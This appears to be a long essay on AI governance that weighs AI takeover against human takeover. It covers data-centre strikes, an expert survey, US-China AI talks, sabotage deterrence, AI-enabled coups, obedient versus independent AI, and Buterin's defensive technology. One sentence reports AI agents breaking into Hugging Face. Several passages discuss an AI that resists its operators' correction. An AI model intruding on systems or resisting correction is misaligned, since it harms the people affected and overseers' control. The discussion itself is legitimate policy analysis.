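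Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that kept researching AI, but he had not written that. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy a data centre, and that he considers the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons a great triumph. He accepts the risk that the other country might respond to such a strike with nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, which may have about 50 of them. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have other countries warn it clearly and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would not let fear of one stop the strike.

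Vice's headline was right about the ranking, since Yudkowsky does think extinction by AI would be worse than a full nuclear exchange. But many people who share that ranking could still oppose a particular strike. Suppose a strike removes *r* percentage points of extinction risk and adds *q* points of nuclear war risk, and a nuclear war would be *L* times as bad as extinction. The strike is worthwhile when

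*r > q × L*

If *q*, the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, were 10% and the data centre had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the strike would be worthwhile even if nuclear war were as bad as extinction. If the data centre had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the strike would be worthwhile only if nuclear war were less than a tenth as bad as extinction. Someone who expects survivors to rebuild might believe it is, but someone who counts mainly the deaths of people now alive probably would not.

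In the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader thought the plan made sense for somebody 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put the risk below 20%. The formula partly supports this reader, because an estimate of 20% usually covers all AI development, and destroying one data centre would remove only part of that risk.

Another reader pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to war. A third answered that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. These precedents are some evidence that strikes on weak states won't lead to war, but hardly any evidence that strikes on Russia or China won't. The plan is therefore far less dangerous if every major nuclear power joins the agreement.

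Yudkowsky argues that governments should be blunt because wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will do. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness. Clear warnings can prevent that kind of mistake, but they are less likely to deter a government that believes them and still thinks superintelligence is its only protection against conquest.

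### Whether a halt would need a world government

An organisation that could find and close every dangerous AI project might use its power for other purposes. Caplan thought a single world government would be the most likely source of lasting totalitarianism, so someone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction has reason to fear a halt enforced by such an organisation.

Yudkowsky replies that in the 1940s and 1950s, some people similarly expected that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb without one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, does not tell ordinary people how to live their daily lives. Almost nobody wants to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre, so a ban would restrict most people very little.

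Barnett and Scher accept that somebody could abuse an Off Switch. They would reduce this danger with a treaty that imposes the same duties on every member and that many states enforce together. They also argue that a race could be worse for freedom, because a state that won it and then halted everyone else's AI would have no equal to restrain it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons gets weaker with time, though. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI chips have many harmless uses, and that AI becomes extremely useful before it becomes dangerous enough to stop. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds every year, it would need about 400 after five years and about two after ten. Inspectors who began by watching a few huge buildings would eventually have to watch small offices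 and homes.

Governments could slow this by restricting research on better algorithms as well as the use of chips. That would affect far fewer people than watching every computer, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. So a halt threatens freedom least if it is short, but Barnett and Scher think it may have to last for decades.

### What governments might agree to

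Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. It received 362 responses, some incomplete. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports that more than 80% expected AI governance to be closer to complete fragmentation than to a system in which all major countries follow common, enforced rules. Asked what was most likely to lead to a binding agreement among many countries, respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China.

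More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal call an accident the trigger for change that respondents found most likely. But respondents said only what an accident would do if it happened, and more than 70% expected a binding treaty to have the same effect.

Some of the same events might increase the danger of human takeover. More than 60% of respondents thought a serious accident would leave the most advanced AI in fewer hands, and 43% thought a binding treaty would do so. A disaster that led governments to stop the race could therefore also lead them to put the remaining AI under the control of a few officials.

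CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84% were based in North America. Only 39% of those who rated their own knowledge called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. The survey is better evidence of what American foreign policy circles consider feasible than of what the Chinese government would accept.

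The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese announcement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

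In mid-November the US and China were still developing their direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

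None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. Still, they go further than many of the survey's respondents might have expected so soon. Governments would need ways to report accidents and compare tests before they could enforce a halt.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rival states that can't agree to stop racing might still deter each other from it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knew this, none would try. The strategy uses the fear of defeat, which makes a race dangerous, to discourage racing.

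People who favour this strategy accept an ongoing risk of conflict because they think both a rival's dominance and a loss of control would be worse. The governments involved don't have to rank these outcomes the same way. China might threaten an American project because it fears American rule, while the United States might threaten a Chinese project because it fears misaligned AI.

The attacks could start with hacking or corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, a state might destroy data centres or the factories that supply them with chips. Barnett and Scher list three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These show that states will sabotage a weapons programme they fear, but not that sabotage reliably works, since North Korea got the bomb anyway. None of the targets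 was a nuclear-armed power as strong as China or the United States.

For deterrence to work, a state has to discover a dangerous project and stop it before the project gives its rival a decisive advantage:

*time to detect + time to sabotage < breakout time*

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Suppose it takes three months to detect a rival's breakout and two more to carry out an attack that stops it. A breakout time of eight months then leaves a margin of three months. If AI systems speed up research and cut the breakout time to four months, the rival finishes before the attack can stop it, so the threat of attack no longer deters it.

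States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also let each other inspect their projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists and thieves but not a rival state's spies and saboteurs, which is an awkward balance. Each act of sabotage might also make the next one harder, because the victim would fix the weakness it exploited.

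The main objection is that the strategy could start the war it is meant to prevent. A government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret bid for dominance, or respond to a cyberattack with missiles. A 1% yearly chance of a great war adds up to about 18% over 20 years. That is as bad as about a 2% chance of extinction to someone who thinks such a war is a tenth as bad as extinction, and about a 9% chance to someone who thinks it is half as bad. The second person should accept the strategy only if it prevents much more AI risk than the first person would require.

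Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that rivals already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other, so the choice is whether they do so with or without rules. They suggest agreeing in advance on which responses fit which provocations, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Better communication would help too. In September the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

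This reply is reasonable if sabotage is likely whatever anyone recommends. But Barnett and Scher doubt that leaders would carry out the more extreme threats, and threats deter only if they are believed. They also point out that two states could give up on dominating each other and still rush to build superintelligence for profit. Unless the threats also cover projects of that kind, deterrence does little to prevent an AI takeover. With enough inspection and dismantling of equipment, deterrence could gradually become an enforced halt.

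### Preventing AI-enabled coups

Even if states never fight over AI, a small group inside one of them might use it to take power. The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, shares Amodei's worry that AI could replace the people whose help a coup has always needed. It describes three ways a coup could then happen:

- A head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
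- Somebody builds secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use throughout the government and army.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, persuasion or military planning.

Under the protections proposed against these dangers, developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even if the company's own leaders ordered it. Outside auditors would check for hidden loyalties in them. Governments would make military AI obey the law instead of one person. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so that courts and legislatures could keep up with the executive.

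People can support these measures without thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Auditing a model for secret loyalties takes few resources and might also reveal misaligned goals, so it helps against both kinds of takeover. Other measures do require a ranking. Giving more institutions access to powerful AI makes it easier for someone to steal or misuse it. A person who thinks a dictatorship would be a hundredth as bad as an engineered plague should want to share access much less widely than someone who thinks the two are about equally bad.

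One objection is that the people who would have to adopt these protections are often the people they would restrain. The CFR survey gives some reason for concern, since only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and nearly 70% expected AI companies to gain more political leverage than any other kind of organisation outside government. Davidson and colleagues can reply that leaders don't yet know who will benefit. A company may accept limits on itself if its competitors accept them too, and a governing party may want protections that will still apply after it loses an election. This reasoning works only while nobody is far enough ahead to expect to win, so it favours acting early.

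### Why obedient AI could be dangerous

Many alignment researchers aim for AI that tries to do what its operators want. Some people who fear human takeover argue that success at this would itself be a catastrophe in the making:

1. An obedient AI system that is far more capable than people gives its operators far more power than anyone has had before.
2. Even if the first operators are kind, they may change, and others will eventually replace them.
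3. Sooner or later an operator will use the power to dominate or destroy others.
4. Therefore, obedient AI will probably lead to a permanent dictatorship or worse if it exists for long enough.

The argument uses Bostrom's distinction between risks that arise during a change and risks that persist for as long as a situation lasts. Misalignment is mostly a risk of the first kind, because it largely disappears once people learn how to build AI that does what they want. The abuse of obedient AI is a continuing risk. Suppose the one-off chance of a misaligned takeover is 20%, and the chance that somebody uses obedient AI to seize permanent power is 0.5% a year. The cumulative chance of a human takeover would then reach 20% after about 45 years and about 63% after 200 years.

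The third step assumes that this yearly risk never becomes very small. If good institutions made it shrink quickly enough, the total risk might stay low for ever, just as a dictatorship might last for ever if it kept getting more secure. But ordinary laws may not be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI system would carry out a president's orders even when the law forbade them, like an army that always puts its commander above the constitution.

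Some who accept the argument want AI that belongs to no one. It would serve society across generations and resist anyone who tried to take control of it, a little like a constitutional court. This means accepting a greater risk of AI takeover, because an AI that resists its operators may also resist correction if its values turn out to be bad. Barnett and Scher think nobody can yet check what goals an advanced system has, which makes such an AI dangerous to build.

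A narrower proposal is for an AI system to refuse to help with a coup but still let people shut it down, much as a soldier can refuse an illegal order without seizing the government. This protects against an AI takeover better than full independence does. But a would-be dictator who can retrain the system could remove its refusal. The proposal would therefore also need a rule that no single person can change the system and that several independent bodies must approve any retraining. How safe this is depends on whether those bodies stay independent.

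### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, whose followers strongly opposed an AI monopoly in his polls, wants to make the world safer without putting anyone in charge of it. In the essay where he reported the polls, he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and favouring those that work without central control. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. Examples include better vaccines, indoor air that doesn't spread disease, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

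Such technologies could lower the risk of both AI takeover and human takeover, since a society that is hard to infect, hack or deceive is also hard to conquer. But Buterin's programme would leave many people with access to powerful AI, which increases the risk that criminals and terrorists would misuse it. The programme suits someone who considers permanent central control, whether by people or by AI, much worse than a disaster the world can recover from.

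Barnett and Scher object that defence has to work against every serious threat. If there were ten dangerous technologies and each defence had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 60%. They expect biological weapons to be much easier to make than to stop, and note that threats of punishment don't deter attackers who are willing to die. They also doubt that having many AI developers would prevent a group from seizing power, since a ruthless group could still use extortion and the gains from AI might still go to very few people.

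A supporter can reply that humanity would probably recover from a failed defence but might never escape a tyranny. Critics of permanent surveillance can make the same reply to Bostrom. The reply fails for weapons that could kill everyone, and it is less persuasive to anyone who gives most weight to people alive today, who would be the victims of a failed defence.

Some forms of control would be much less intrusive than a police state. Companies that make DNA to order could check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI systems could watch for dangerous activity and then erase what they saw, so that no official could read it. People would still have to trust whoever designed the monitoring, but not every officer who ran it.

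Whether Buterin's programme is needed also depends on how widely the most advanced AI spreads. Brandt and Segal found that 54% of experts expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build it by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three. If it spreads widely, a halt and deterrence by sabotage will be harder to maintain, and defence will matter whatever else governments do. Protections against coups will matter more if only a few can build it.

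In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and proposed making people legally liable for harm from AI. In case that was not enough, he considered requiring large AI chips to get fresh approval every week from several international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If the bodies withheld approval, most of the world's AI computing power would stop for a year or two. The approval would apply to all such chips or to none, so no government could shut down its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This is close to the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher want, although Buterin fears central control more than they do. The measure would not stop chips made in secret without the approval mechanism, so governments would still need some way to find them.
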